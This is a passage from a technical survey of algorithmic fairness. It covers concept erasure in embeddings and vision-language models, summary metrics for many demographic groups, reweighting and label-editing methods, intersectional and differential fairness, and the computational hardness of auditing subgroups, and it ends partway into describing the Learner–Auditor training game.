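
The constrained models have a smaller average gap than every version of INLP on both datasets, partly because they directly limit the true-positive gaps that the test measures, while INLP only hides the attributes from linear classifiers. INLP's practical advantage is that it works on a finished model that nobody can retrain.

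### What a classifier can still learn after erasure

A nonlinear classifier can still recover a protected attribute after the groups' means have been made equal. After 35 rounds of INLP, a linear classifier could no longer tell male-leaning from female-leaning words, but a small neural network still could, with 85.0% accuracy. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that recovering an attribute gets steadily harder as its method keeps fewer dimensions. The method almost completely erased a three-class gender attribute from word vectors. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) tracks how much useful information a representation loses as nonlinear protection increases, and finds that more capable models lose less.

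An attribute can also leak through a later classifier, even one whose scores are linear. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) proves under certain assumptions that a classifier with two labels cannot leak a two-group attribute that the representation guards. A classifier with more labels can leak it. Suppose one group occupies the top-right and bottom-left quarters of a plane, and the other group the remaining two. Both groups have their mean at the centre, so a linear predictor learns nothing about the group. But a classifier with four labels can give each quarter its own label, which reveals the group.

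In a test on BERT representations of biographies, classifiers with four to eight labels recovered gender perfectly after erasure. These classifiers were trained specifically to reveal gender, so the result shows that leakage is possible, but not that an ordinary profession classifier would cause it.

A more common problem arises within each label. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues warned that even when a classifier cannot predict gender across a whole dataset, one can still predict it among nurses alone. In their classification experiments, they therefore trained each round's gender classifier on one randomly chosen profession. LEACE's results on biographies show why this matters. Erasing gender reduced the true-positive gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the profession classifier on the edited representations raised it to 0.158.

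He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that if the attribute is associated with the label, a representation cannot guard the attribute both overall and within each label unless it also loses all linear information about the label. Suppose 80% of group A and 20% of group B have a disease, and a score is 1 for everyone who has it and 0 for everyone else. The score reveals nothing about the group beyond the diagnosis, but its mean is 0.8 in group A and 0.2 in group B. Subtracting 0.6 from group A's scores equalises the means, but sick people then score 0.4 in group A and 1 in group B, so the score reveals the group among the sick.

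He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The figures below are AUROC scores, where 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to a perfect ranking:

| Test | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
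|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting a tube among patients with the same diagnosis, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE, a variant of LEACE, equalises the means within each diagnosis but not overall. It preserved much more useful information than LEACE but did not reduce leakage within each diagnosis any further. In a second test, on 85 pairs of attributes in face photographs, it helped only when the two attributes were strongly associated. Choosing between LEACE and TC-LEACE resembles choosing between demographic parity and equal opportunity.

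With two labels and two groups, TC-LEACE removes up to two directions instead of one. In general, $L$ labels and $K$ groups can require removing up to $L(K - 1)$ directions. With 28 professions, the maximum is 28 directions for two sexes and 1,092 for 40 intersectional groups.

### Five racial groups in vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, represent a picture as many vectors, called visual tokens. Some tokens cover a face and others only the background, so erasing the same directions from all of them can do unnecessary damage. In *GGSS*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) rotate each token by a different amount.

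The method starts from 480 photographs that show each person in versions with five perceived races and two genders. For each person, it measures how the model's representation of each racial version differs from the average of the five. It then keeps the four main directions of difference, following the $K - 1$ rule. When the model runs, the method rotates each token towards a version of itself without these four components. Tokens with a larger racial component rotate further, and every token keeps its length.

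Sun and colleagues tested four models with two questions about race and one about gender. One race question asked about a pictured person's salary or education, and the other asked which of two versions of the same person earned more. The table shows the average change in measured bias, leaving out tests on which a model had no bias to begin with. INLP and LEACE appear in versions adapted to these models:

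| Method | Pixtral-12B | LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | LLaVA-Mistral-7B | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGSS | −55% | −90% | −80% | −60% |
| INLP | −31% | −86% | −78% | −49% |
| LEACE | −71% | −45% | −52% | −26% |

GGSS had the best average, although LEACE beat it on Pixtral. Results on a single question could be misleading. On Pixtral, INLP removed 98% of the difference between races on the first race question but increased the bias on the second by 22%, and it lowered the model's score on a general ability test by 6.1 percentage points. GGSS changed scores on that test by at most 0.6 points in any model. Sun and colleagues chose the strength of each method on the same questions they report, so all the reductions may be somewhat overstated.

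A rotation of this kind is not an affine map, so correcting for gender after race could undo some of the correction for race. Sun and colleagues corrected the two attributes separately and left intersectional groups to future work. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) targeted gender, race and age together by editing individual features inside the model, and reduced the skew towards particular groups by 11.4% for gender, 12.0% for race and 19.5% for age.

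## Fair classifiers when one attribute has more than two groups

Many methods try to equalise a classifier's decisions rather than change its internal representations. Demographic parity requires one equality between approval rates for two groups and $K - 1$ independent equalities for $K$ groups. If white and Black applicants have the same approval rate, and Black and Asian applicants do too, the white and Asian rates must also match. But when the rates differ, there are $K(K-1)/2$ pairs of groups to compare. Three groups form 3 pairs, and the seven race and ethnicity categories in New York City's hiring rule form 21.

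Checking $K - 1$ pairs is enough to establish exact equality but not approximate equality. If five groups have rates of 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60%, each group differs from the next by only 5 points, but the first and last differ by 20.

Closing the gap between two groups can widen the gap with a third. Suppose a bank approves 50% of white applicants, 30% of Black applicants and 70% of Asian applicants. Raising the white rate to 70% closes the gap with Asian applicants but doubles the gap with Black applicants, from 20 percentage points to 40.

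### Summarising many gaps in one number

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) uses the term meta-metric for a measure that combines the results for all groups into one number. The table applies four such measures to the bank, assuming the three groups are equally large. Here $r_a$ is the selection rate of group $a$ and $r$ is the overall rate.

| Measure | Formula | Bank example | Value if the rates are equal |
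|---|---|---|---|
| Largest minus smallest rate | $\max_a r_a - \min_a r_a$ | 40 points | 0 |
| Worst ratio | $\min_a r_a \,/\, \max_a r_a$ | 0.43 | 1 |
| Largest distance from the overall rate | $\max_a \lvert r_a - r \rvert$ | 20 points | 0 |
| Mutual information | $I(A; \hat{Y})$, defined below | 0.055 | 0 |

Replacing selection rates with true-positive rates turns the first three into measures of equal opportunity. Calculating mutual information only over people whose true outcome is favourable has the same effect.

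The difference between the largest and smallest rates is easy to interpret, but it depends on only two groups. The other groups' rates could all be near the largest, near the smallest or spread out in between.

The worst ratio has the same limitation, and it also doesn't show the absolute size of the gap. Rates of 1% and 2% give a ratio of 0.5, as do rates of 40% and 80%. The ratio depends, too, on which decision the analyst counts. Approval rates of 96% and 98% have a ratio of 0.98, but the matching refusal rates of 4% and 2% have a ratio of 0.5.

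Comparing each group with the overall rate takes only $K$ comparisons. But two groups on opposite sides of the overall rate, like the bank's Black and Asian applicants, can be much further from each other than either is from that rate. A very large group will also be close to the overall rate whatever the other groups' rates are, because it largely determines the overall rate.

Monnier and colleagues use mutual information in their method MIFair. It measures how much a person's group reveals about the decision:

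$$I(A; \hat{Y}) = \sum_{a} \sum_{y} P(A = a, \hat{Y} = y)\, \ln \frac{P(A = a, \hat{Y} = y)}{P(A = a)\, P(\hat{Y} = y)}$$

The fraction compares how often a group and a decision occur together with how often they would if they were independent. The formula works for any number of groups and labels, and the result is zero only if every group has the same decision rates. However, it weights groups by size. If a bank refused everyone in a group that made up 1% of applicants and approved half of everyone else, the score would be about 0.007. A 12-point gap in approval rates between two equally large groups would give about the same score.

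The choice of measure can change which model appears fairest. Consider three invented models, each with four equally large groups:

| | One group apart | Two blocks | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | 20%, 80%, 80%, 80% | 20%, 20%, 80%, 80% | 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% |
| Largest minus smallest rate | 60 points | 60 points | 60 points |
| Largest distance from the overall rate | 45 points | 30 points | 30 points |
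| Average distance from the overall rate | 22.5 points | 30 points | 20 points |
| Mutual information | 0.147 | 0.193 | 0.106 |
| Pairs more than 10 points apart | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

All three models have the same largest gap. The model with one group apart does worst on the largest distance, the model with two blocks has the worst average distance and mutual information, and the evenly spread model has the most unequal pairs.

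The same thing happens with real data. In *Beyond Base Metric*, Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) trained seven models to predict income and compared their true-positive rates across ten groups defined by sex and race. Each model was the fairest on at least one measure. One was the fairest by both mutual information and the largest gap, but the most biased by the number of pairs of groups whose gap exceeded a threshold. They also ranked 1,000 random sets of rates with several measures. Correlations between the rankings, where 1 means the same order, ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 for four groups and from 0.49 to 0.79 for eight. The choice of measure therefore tends to matter more as the number of groups grows.

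MIFair also uses mutual information during training, by adding it to the prediction error with a weight $\eta$. It estimates the rates from each small batch of training data, so every batch needs members of every group. Monnier and colleagues compared it with a method that penalises the sum of the groups' distances from the overall rate. The test used income data with 20 groups:

| Model | Accuracy | Sum of distances | Mutual information |
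|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 84.6% | 1.10 | 0.0283 |
| MIFair, strongest penalty in the comparison | 78.8% | 0.191 | 0.0045 |
| Rival method, strongest penalty in the comparison | 60.2% | 0.081 | 0.0054 |

Each method did better on the measure it was designed to reduce. But about three quarters of the people in this dataset have low incomes, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be about 75% accurate and have no gaps. The rival's model is less accurate than that, and MIFair's is only about 4 percentage points more accurate.

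### How merging groups hides a gap

If the bank pools its Black and Asian applicants, their combined approval rate is 50%, the same as the white rate. The difference is then 0, the ratio is 1 and the mutual information is 0, although the bank approves Asian applicants 40 points more often than Black applicants. A pooled rate lies between the rates it combines, so merging groups can shrink the largest gap but never increase it.

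A training method that uses merged groups also cannot detect gaps between the groups that were merged. This is why correcting only for Caucasian and non-Caucasian defendants left gaps between the finer ethnic groups in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*. The data came from COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether US defendants will reoffend. A fuller correction did better, but it covered gender as well as detailed ethnicity, so the comparison does not show exactly how much of the improvement came from separating the ethnic groups.

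### Penalising dependence on the group

The paper's method adds a penalty to the prediction error during training:

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{dependence between predictions and protected attributes}$$

The method measures the dependence between predictions and protected attributes using distance covariance, which compares people in pairs. For each pair, it calculates the distance between their predictions and the distance between their protected attributes. Distance covariance is positive if predictions tend to differ more between people with different attributes, and zero only if the predictions are independent of the attributes.

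The method turns each group into a list of zeros with a single one, such as (1, 0, 0) for white, (0, 1, 0) for Black and (0, 0, 1) for Asian. Every group is then equally far from every other, so there is no need to merge groups or choose a reference group. In the bank example, two applicants from different groups get different decisions 52.7% of the time, compared with 50% for two applicants drawn at random from all applicants, so the penalty is positive. If the bank pools Black and Asian applicants, both figures are 50% and the penalty is zero, so the penalty does nothing to reduce the 40-point gap.

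Because the method compares people rather than groups, its computing time grows with the square of the number of people. Adding groups increases it much less.

The paper's preferred version joins several attributes into one longer list, which also covers their combinations. An alternative version penalises associations among the attributes, such as the one between age and ethnicity. Changing the predictions cannot remove those associations, so training can become unstable.

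The paper tested the joined version on COMPAS with gender, four ethnic categories and age. The share of the variation in predictions that lay between groups fell from 25.0% to 9.1%, and accuracy fell from 66.3% to 63.2%. A second test used 100,000 motor insurance policies, with gender and ten regions of residence as the attributes. That share fell from 8.1% to 0.6%, with a small loss of accuracy. The insurance model did not use gender or region as inputs, so an insurer would need to know them only during training.

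### Reweighting carries over unchanged

Amsterdam corrected its welfare model by reweighting, a method that Kamiran and Calders described in 2012. Every training example with group $a$ and label $y$ gets the same weight:

$$w(a, y) = \frac{P(A = a)\, P(Y = y)}{P(A = a, Y = y)}$$

The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and label were independent, and the denominator is how common it actually is. Nothing in the formula requires two groups. With $K$ groups and two labels, there are $2K$ weights. Suppose the bank trains a model on 100 past applications from each group:

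| Group | Approved | Refused | Weight if approved | Weight if refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Black | 30 | 70 | 1.67 | 0.71 |
| Asian | 70 | 30 | 0.71 | 1.67 |

After weighting, every group counts as having 50 approvals and 50 refusals. If the bank pools Black and Asian applicants, all the weights equal 1 and reweighting does nothing. Amsterdam's weights distinguished only between Western and non-Western nationalities, so they could not correct differences among non-Western nationalities.

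Software can force groups into two categories even when the formula does not require it. In an older version of AIF360, IBM's open-source fairness toolkit, the reweighting function requires the user to sort groups into "privileged" and "unprivileged". The bank's white applicants do better than Black applicants but worse than Asian applicants, so they fit neither category.

Researchers have also extended reweighting to continuous attributes. *FairReweighing* (2025) applied it to the Black, white and Asian shares of each community's population in a crime-prediction model. A measure of unfairness fell from 0.201 to 0.051 for the Black share and from 0.274 to 0.048 for the white share. It stayed at 0.002 for the Asian share, where there was little to correct.

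Reweighting moves every group towards the overall rate, so groups above that rate lose favourable predictions. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, show that in a logistic regression that includes the group as an input, reweighting shifts the log-odds for group $a$ by

$$\operatorname{logit} P(Y = 1) - \operatorname{logit} P(Y = 1 \mid A = a), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

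This holds for large samples and a correctly specified model. In the bank example, the shift is +0.85 for Black applicants, 0 for white applicants and −0.85 for Asian applicants. The largest group has the most influence on the target. If 80% of applicants were Asian and 10% each were Black and white, the overall rate would be 64%. The shift would then be −0.27 for Asian applicants and +1.42 for Black applicants.

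Ionescu and colleagues measured the harm from reweighting in simulations of two groups. The model had to detect an event, such as an illness, that was more common in one group (13.5%) than in the other (10%). When the group with more cases made up 20% of the population, reweighting raised the share of its cases that the model missed from 30.7% to 36.8%. Overall accuracy did not reveal this harm, because it changed by less than 0.1 points. The gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions only halved, from 4.1 to 2.1 points, because balanced training labels do not guarantee balanced predictions.

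These simulations assumed that the labels were correct. If doctors had missed many cases in one group, that group's recorded rate would be too low, and raising its predictions could correct the error.

### Methods that need a common target

Other two-group methods explicitly favour one group over the other. Kamiran and Calders also describe "massaging", which changes some training labels. With two groups, an analyst can change some refusals to approvals in the disadvantaged group, and the same number of approvals to refusals in the favoured group, until the approval rates match.

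With three groups, repeating this for each pair undoes earlier corrections:

| Step | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Match white and Black | 40% | 40% | 70% |
| Match Black and Asian | 40% | 55% | 55% |
| Match white and Asian | 47.5% | 55% | 47.5% |

Further rounds would bring the rates closer to 50%, but the analyst can reach 50% in one step by using it as the common target for all groups. This means changing 20 Black refusals to approvals and 20 Asian approvals to refusals, and leaving the white labels unchanged.

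Setting a different score cut-off for each group works the same way. The analyst chooses a target rate and finds the cut-off that produces it in each group, but the bank then needs to know each applicant's group when it makes a decision.

The target is a policy choice. Using the overall rate keeps the number of approvals at 150 out of 300 but takes some away from Asian applicants. Raising every group to 70% takes no approvals away but requires the bank to approve 210 applications.

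*One-vs.-One Mitigation of Intersectional Bias* (2020) reuses existing two-group methods for more than two groups by applying them to pairs of groups. However, the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 for five groups to 190 for 20 groups.

### Reduction to binary: several groups and several labels

A classifier that assigns applicants to one of several loan products has more than two labels, and it may also have to be fair to more than two groups. *A Reduction to Binary Approach for Debiasing Multiclass Datasets* (Alabdulmohsin, Schrouff and Koyejo, 2022) splits this problem into one yes-or-no problem per label. "Binary" in the title refers to the labels, and each problem can include any number of groups.

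Their method, R2B, edits the training labels before anyone trains a classifier. Each person has a score for every label, and the scores add up to 1. If $f_y$ is the score for label $y$, the goal is

$$\max_{y} \Big( \max_{a} \mathbb{E}[f_y \mid A = a] - \min_{a} \mathbb{E}[f_y \mid A = a] \Big) \le \varepsilon$$

In other words, for every label, the highest and lowest group averages may differ by at most $\varepsilon$.

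Correcting each label separately is not enough, because a person's scores may no longer add up to 1, and rescaling them can bring the bias back. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues give an example with three people, two groups and three labels:

| Person | Group | Original scores | Each label corrected | Rescaled to add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 1, 0.50, 0 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 |
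| 2 | B | 1, 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.40 |
| 3 | A | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

The largest gap between the group averages is 0.75 at first. Correcting each label reduces it to 0, but rescaling raises it to 0.10.

R2B therefore alternates between the two requirements:

1. For each label separately, find the scores between 0 and 1 that stay closest to the current targets while keeping the group averages within $\varepsilon$ of one another.
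2. Adjust each person's scores so that they add up to 1.
3. Record how far the scores from steps 1 and 2 disagree, and use this to adjust the targets for the next round.
4. Repeat until the two sets of scores agree, which usually takes 50 to 100 rounds.

Because step 1 treats each label separately, a computer can process all the labels in parallel.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues prove that the procedure converges to the best solution, meaning the scores closest to the original labels that satisfy the fairness limit. They also bound the bias of a classifier trained on the edited labels. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, its largest gap is no more than

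$$\varepsilon + 2\tau + 2d + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2LK/\delta)}{2 n_0}}$$

Here $L$ is the number of labels, $K$ the number of groups and $n_0$ the size of the smallest group; $\tau$ measures how far the classifier's group averages differ from the edited labels in training, and $d$ measures how flexible the classifier is.

The number of groups appears only inside a logarithm, so it matters much less than the size of the smallest group. With three labels, three groups, at least 1,000 people per group and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is about 0.054. Increasing the number of groups to 40 raises it only to 0.065, but reducing the smallest group to 100 people raises it to 0.17.

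In tests on artificial data with five groups, R2B left less bias than the alternatives. In one case, a rival method that corrected each label separately reduced the gap in the training labels to below 0.01, but rescaling raised it back above 0.22.

The only real data with more than two groups came from a skin-disease task with 27 diagnoses, where the protected attributes were sex and age (in four bands). R2B reduced the largest gap from 11.1 to 5.0 points without reducing accuracy. But correcting each label separately with another method reduced it to 5.1 points, and a single round of R2B reduced it to 4.8, so the extra rounds had no clear benefit on this task.

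R2B can enforce demographic parity but not equal opportunity, because it edits the labels before there is a trained classifier whose errors can be compared across groups. When Alabdulmohsin and colleagues added strong artificial bias to census data with two groups, R2B reduced the gap between the groups' average scores from 26.5 to 1.1 points for one classifier, but the difference between the groups' prediction losses rose from 2.0 to 31.3 points. Some increase was likely, because the test labels contained the same artificial bias that R2B had removed from the training labels.

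## Fairness for each attribute and fairness for their combinations

Suppose half of a population is Black and half is white, and men make up half of each racial group. A classifier accepts all the Black men and all the white women, and nobody else. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, use this example to show how a classifier can look fair on race and on sex while treating their combinations as unequally as possible:

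| Selection rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

They call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to get a desired result. Fairness gerrymandering can also happen by accident. It affects equal opportunity as well as demographic parity. If half the people in each of the four groups would repay a loan, the true-positive rates equal the selection rates in the table.

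### Why fairness carries over in only one direction

If every intersectional group has the same selection rate, every broader group has that rate too. The rate for women, for example, is a weighted average of the rates for women of each race:

$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid \text{woman}) = \sum_{r} P(\text{race} = r \mid \text{woman})\; P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid \text{woman, race} = r)$$

If all the rates on the right are 40%, their average is 40% whatever the weights. The same holds for men and for each race, so demographic parity across intersections guarantees demographic parity for each attribute. Merging groups never widens the largest gap, so even when the rates differ, the gap between women and men cannot exceed the largest gap between intersections. Yang and colleagues prove that fairness across intersections implies fairness for each attribute under a wide class of fairness measures, including equal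 opportunity.

The converse fails because very different rates can have the same average, as in the example of Black men and white women. That classifier is artificial, but Yang and colleagues also show how a classifier can end up with a similar pattern simply by being as accurate as possible. Their example has three independent attributes, each of which half the population has. The favourable true outcome has a base rate of 50%. Each attribute that a person has multiplies this rate by 1.2, and each one that the person lacks multiplies it by 0.8. The table compares the true rates with the selection rates of two classifiers, each as accurate as its fairness constraint allows:

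| Attributes a person has | True rate | Fair on each attribute | Fair on all intersections |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 86.4% | 46.4% | 38.4% |
| Two | 57.6% | 57.6% | 38.4% |
| One | 38.4% | 38.4% | 38.4% |
| None | 25.6% | 65.6% | 38.4% |

The middle classifier selects half of the people with each attribute and half of those without it. But it favours the group with the lowest true rate over the group with the highest. Changing these two groups' rates is the most efficient way to meet the constraints, because each change helps with all three attributes. Other classifiers do equally well, but in all of them the group with no attributes is 19.2 points ahead of the group with all three.

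Requiring fairness on all intersections prevents this but makes the classifier less accurate. Its selection rates differ from the true rates by 0.148 on average, compared with 0.1 for the classifier that is fair only on each attribute separately.

### Differential fairness

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, propose a measure that compares intersectional groups directly. A classifier is $\varepsilon$-differentially fair if, for every decision $y$ and every two intersectional groups $s$ and $s'$,

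$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{P(\hat{Y} = y \mid s)}{P(\hat{Y} = y \mid s')} \le e^{\varepsilon}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0, all the groups have the same rates. If it is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, one group can be three times as likely as another to get a loan.

Foulds and colleagues started from the four-fifths guideline in US federal regulations, which treats a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. A ratio of 0.8 corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.223. Unlike the guideline, differential fairness also covers the unfavourable decision, so a large ratio between refusal rates raises $\varepsilon$ even when the approval rates are almost equal.

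The averaging argument works for ratios too. When an auditor merges intersections into broader groups, the highest rate cannot rise and the lowest cannot fall, so $\varepsilon$ cannot increase. Any upper limit on $\varepsilon$ for the full intersections therefore holds for every partial combination.

An example about university admissions shows how much a check on each attribute can miss. Foulds and colleagues adapted the figures from a comparison of kidney stone treatments:

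| Admitted | Gender A | Gender B | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) | 315 of 357 (88.2%) |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) | 247 of 343 (72.0%) |
| Both races | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) | |

Gender A has the higher admission rate within each race but the lower rate overall, because most applicants of gender A belong to race 2. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Someone auditing gender alone would conclude that gender A is at a disadvantage. The ratio of the lower admission rate to the higher is 0.94 for gender and 0.82 for race, so both attributes pass the four-fifths test. But the ratio of the lowest intersectional rate to the highest is 0.74, which fails the test. The value of $\varepsilon$ is 0.233 for gender, 0.867 for race and 1.511 for the intersections.

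Averaging only works when the broader groups are made up of the groups that the auditor compared. Suppose one department admits 80% of both its male and female applicants, and another admits 20% of both. If 75% of men and 25% of women apply to the first department and the rest apply to the second, the university admits 65% of men and 35% of women. This example contradicts a theorem stated by Foulds and colleagues, that fairness within every department carries over to the whole university.

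They also trained classifiers to keep $\varepsilon$ low. On census income data, with a target of 0.223 (the four-fifths value), accuracy fell from 83.9% to 82.3%. $\varepsilon$ fell from 1.646 to 0.379 for the classifier's predicted probabilities, but only from 2.115 to 1.676 for its yes-or-no decisions, so one group was still more than five times as likely as another to get one of the two decisions. The results were better on the COMPAS reoffending data, where a target of 0 reduced $\varepsilon$ for decisions from 0.897 to 0.207 and accuracy from 70.0% to 68.6%.

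### When disparities multiply

Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, ask when an auditor can work out the disparity between intersections from the disparities for each attribute. For the favourable decision, this is possible under two conditions:

- The attributes are independent in the population, so that knowing a person's race gives no information about their sex.
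- The attributes are also independent among the people who receive the favourable decision.

For two attributes with values $a_1$ and $a_2$, Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid a_1, a_2) = P(\hat{Y} = 1) \times \frac{P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid a_1)}{P(\hat{Y} = 1)} \times \frac{P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid a_2)}{P(\hat{Y} = 1)}$$

Each attribute multiplies the overall selection rate by its own factor, so the ratios multiply and their logarithms add. If $u_k$ is the logarithm of the highest selection rate divided by the lowest for attribute $k$, and $u^*$ is the same quantity for the intersections, then

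$$u^* = u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_M$$

Suppose a company hires 40% of male applicants and 34% of female applicants, and also 40% of white applicants and 34% of Black applicants. All four groups are equally large, apart from their overlap, so the overall rate is 37%. Under the two conditions, the rates for the intersections are:

| Selection rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43.2% | 36.8% | 40% |
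| Black | 36.8% | 31.2% | 34% |
| Both races | 40% | 34% | 37% |

The ratio of selection rates is 0.85 for both sex and race, so each attribute passes the four-fifths test. But the ratio between Black women and white men is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, which fails. Small disparities compound as the number of attributes grows. With a ratio of 0.95 for each attribute, the ratio between the group disadvantaged on every attribute and the group advantaged on every attribute is 0.77 for five attributes and 0.60 for ten.

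The second condition is essential. In the example of Black men and white women, race and sex are independent in the population, but among the people accepted, knowing someone's race is enough to know their sex. The ratio is 1 for each attribute, so the formula predicts a ratio of 1 for the intersections, but the true ratio is 0.

Molina and Loiseau state their main result for all decisions at once, which requires the attributes to be independent among refused applicants too. With a yes-or-no decision, at most one attribute can then have unequal selection rates, so at most one contributes to the sum. If race and sex both affected the selection rate and were independent among both accepted and refused applicants, they would be correlated in the population as a whole, which the first condition rules out. The version in their appendix, which covers only the favourable decision, does not have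 this problem.

### What remains without independence

Molina and Loiseau acknowledge that real data almost never satisfy their conditions. They therefore prove a bound for the general case, which allows for some exceptions. Draw a decision at random, then draw the intersectional groups of two people who received it. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the logarithm of the ratio between those groups' rates for that decision is at most

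$$\max_{y} \sum_{k} u_k(y) + \frac{2\sqrt{2}\, s^*}{\sqrt{\delta}}, \qquad s^* = \left(\sigma^{2/3} + \sigma_y^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}$$

The first term is the sum from the independent case, for the decision $y$ that makes it largest. The second is a margin for dependence between the attributes. Each combination of attributes has a ratio of its actual frequency to the frequency it would have if the attributes were independent. The standard deviation of the logarithm of this ratio is $\sigma$, and $\sigma_y$ is the same quantity among people who received decision $y$.

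The margin grows quickly. Suppose both standard deviations are only 0.035, so that combinations are typically about 3.5% more or less common than independence would imply. With $\delta$ = 0.1, the margin is about 0.89. Adding this to the 0.325 from the hiring example lowers the guaranteed ratio from 0.72 to about 0.30. The guarantee also leaves out up to 10% of the random pairs, which could include everyone in the worst-treated group.

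Molina and Loiseau say their bounds are not very effective, but suggest using the simple sum as an estimate. They tested it on a classifier that predicted poverty from US census data on about 2.5 million people, with eight protected attributes at a time. On average, the sum was reasonably close to the true disparity between intersections. To improve the estimate, they group some attributes where there are enough data, measure the disparity between the intersections in each group directly, and add the results.

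The sum can also greatly understate inequality between intersections. One test on artificial data used ten two-group attributes and effectively gave each of the 1,024 intersections a random selection rate. Each group defined by a single attribute covers 512 intersections, so its selection rate averages out to about one half. The two groups of each attribute therefore have nearly equal rates, and the sum is close to 0.

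### Why checking every subgroup is hard

The safest approach is to measure the intersections. This is easy for the 23 groups in New York City's hiring rule, but one census dataset with 12 protected attributes has more than 56 million possible combinations. Kearns and colleagues also allow infinitely many subgroups defined by weighted scores, such as all the people whose weighted sum of age, income and other protected attributes exceeds some cut-off.

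An auditor has to restrict which subgroups count. Any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies, so none could satisfy a rule that protected every possible set. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only subgroups that a simple rule on protected attributes can describe. They measure unfairness to a subgroup by multiplying its share of the population by the gap between its selection rate and the overall rate, which gives small groups less weight.

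With this measure, finding the worst-treated subgroup is a prediction problem. Suppose a classifier accepts half of all applicants, and an auditor guesses that it accepts exactly the members of subgroup $g$. The share of correct guesses is

$$\frac{1}{2} + 2\,P(g)\left(P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid g) - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

In the opening example, the guess "accepts only Black men" is correct for everyone except white women, or 75% of people. The formula also gives 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the classifier accepts too few members of a subgroup, guessing that it rejects only that subgroup does better than chance. The subgroup that best predicts the decisions, in either direction, is therefore the one with the greatest unfairness.

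Agnostic learning means looking for the best rule of a given type when no rule fits perfectly. A weak form of it only requires a rule that does somewhat better than chance whenever a good enough rule exists. Kearns and colleagues prove that a fast method for auditing subgroups would give a fast method for this weak form, and vice versa. Theorists have shown that, under standard assumptions, no method for the weak form is fast on all data when the rules are combinations of attributes or weighted scores. Under the same assumptions, no method for auditing subgroups defined by such rules can be fast on all data.

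### What the hardness result leaves open

This result is about how running time grows with the number of attributes in the worst case. With few attributes, a computer can simply list the groups. Yang and colleagues did this for all the partial and full combinations that occurred in three datasets, and trained fair classifiers on them. Their results were about as good as those of the method from Kearns and colleagues, which searches for subgroups instead of listing them, and their faster version took much less time:

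| Average training time | Listing the groups | Searching for subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Census income | 700 seconds | 2,214 seconds |
| German credit | 13 seconds | 822 seconds |
| Law school | 18 seconds | 1,674 seconds |

With many attributes, an auditor can use ordinary learning methods such as logistic regression, which often work well even on problems that are hard in the worst case. The equivalence between learning and auditing holds for each dataset separately, so a method that solves the learning problem on one dataset also solves the auditing problem on it. Anyone can check an unfairly treated subgroup that the method finds, but if it finds none, the auditor may not know whether it missed one.

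Researchers have also asked whether the problem gets easier when the data follow a known distribution. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) studies protected attributes that follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. It gives an efficient approximation method for subgroups defined by weighted scores with a cut-off at the centre of the data, so that each subgroup contains half the population. When the cut-off can be anywhere, it is hard even to determine whether an unfairly treated subgroup exists. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) extends the hardness result to cut-offs at the centre. This is compatible with the approximation method because that method is efficient only for a fixed level of accuracy and can slow down sharply as the required accuracy increases.

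### The Learner and Auditor game

To train a fair classifier, Kearns and colleagues set up a game between two algorithms. The Learner minimises prediction errors plus a penalty for unfairness, and the Auditor maximises that penalty. They apply the game to false-positive rates, where a false positive is a person with true label 0 whom the classifier labels 1. For every subgroup, the gap between its false-positive rate and the overall rate, weighted by the subgroup's size, should be at most $\gamma$.

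The version they tested works as follows:

1. Start with any classifier and no penalties.
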